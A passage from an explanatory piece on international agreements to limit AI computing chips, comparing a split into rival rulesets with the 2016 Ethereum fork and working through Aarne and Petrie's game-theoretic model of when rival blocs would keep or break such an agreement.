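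With separate rulesets, each bloc would also repair its own chips. If engineers in D found a flaw that both designs shared, D and E could fix their chips without telling the other bloc. Still, a split may be better than a deadlock that shuts down everyone's chips, and each bloc could go on enforcing some limit. The danger would depend mostly on whether the blocs still verified each other's limits in some other way.

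### The Ethereum split of 2016

Ethereum is a public ledger of digital money kept by thousands of computers, which accept a new entry only if it follows the rules in their software. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and took about 3.6 million ether, the ledger's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. Most of the leading developers supported a rule change to let investors recover the money, and it took effect on 20 July. A minority objected to rewriting the result of a valid transaction and kept the old rules. Their ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic.

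Both ledgers had the same history up to the split, and nothing in the code established which was the rightful successor. At first, someone could copy a payment signed for one ledger onto the other, because the signature was valid on both. Chips would have the same problem if the two blocs kept some of the same keys, so every update would need to name the group of chips it was for. The smaller ledger, Ethereum Classic, was also easier to attack because relatively few computers protected it, and attackers rewrote parts of it in 2019 and 2020.

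The parallel is limited because Ethereum's users could choose their software and even run both versions, while the owner of a locked chip can do neither. Copying a ledger also takes almost no resources, whereas each AI chip can use only one list of approvers at a time. The Ethereum dispute was about money, and no government saw the other side's ledger as a military threat.

### A model of when states would stay

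Aarne and Petrie model an agreement as a game between two rival blocs. Each bloc can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one detects a violation by the other, it stops restraining itself and a race begins. The model uses four quantities.

- U(C) is the value to each bloc of an agreement that both keep. The model sets it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A figure of 1.5 means that a bloc values winning one and a half times as much as the agreement.
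- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or loss of control over AI. Each side then gets 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a bloc wins the race if it was the first to break the agreement and no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race also counts as 0. A bloc therefore has no reason to break the agreement first if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

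Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two terms then multiply to 1.35, so cooperation holds if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A bloc would therefore need odds of nearly three to one in its favor to gain from cheating.

They chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of states. U(W) would be close to 1 for states that care mainly about keeping what they have, and might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value every extra resource equally. For P(doom), they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. They argue that the risk would be higher without any coordination, and higher still if it included lesser catastrophes.

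If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a bloc that is certain to win is better off not cheating. Setting P(W|D) to 1 turns the condition into U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their condition and is correct only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) were 4, their formula would give a threshold of 25 percent instead of the correct 75 percent.

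| U(W) | P(doom) | Cheating pays if P(W\|D) is above | Cheating never pays if P(doom) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 80% |

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. In the last row, even a bloc with equal chances in the race would gain by breaking the agreement.

The same condition applies to joining. If the leading bloc has an 80 percent chance of winning without an agreement, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to the bloc, so it would stay out. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the other bloc offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

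### Which kind of agreement is more stable

Aarne and Petrie expect P(W|D) to stay fairly close to 0.5 when chips only report. It could be much higher when chips enforce the rules, because the betrayed bloc's chips would still be locked. Opening enclosures one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw might free thousands of chips quickly. With the same values as before, cheating is worth 0.74 if P(W|D) is 0.55 and 1.15 if it is 0.85.

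This comparison supports Aarne and Petrie's general preference for verification, but it leaves out how likely a bloc is to find such a flaw. Locked chips might be safer if such flaws were very rare, even though each one would be more dangerous.

Verification also has a drawback if the agreement collapses. Both blocs would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately switch to forbidden work, so the race could be unusually fast and dangerous. In the model, a higher P(doom) makes the agreement more stable, because the worse consequences of failure make cheating less attractive.

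The model's least realistic assumption is probably that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for P(W|D) would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a bloc almost certain to win could use some of its lead to make its AI safer, so a high P(doom) might deter it less than the formula implies.

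Real violations also vary in severity. A state might refuse one inspection or secretly study ways to open an enclosure, and its rivals would have to decide whether that justified a race. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small violation if the state responsible temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections. But if inspectors found a secret data center, other states would wonder how many others the inspectors had missed.
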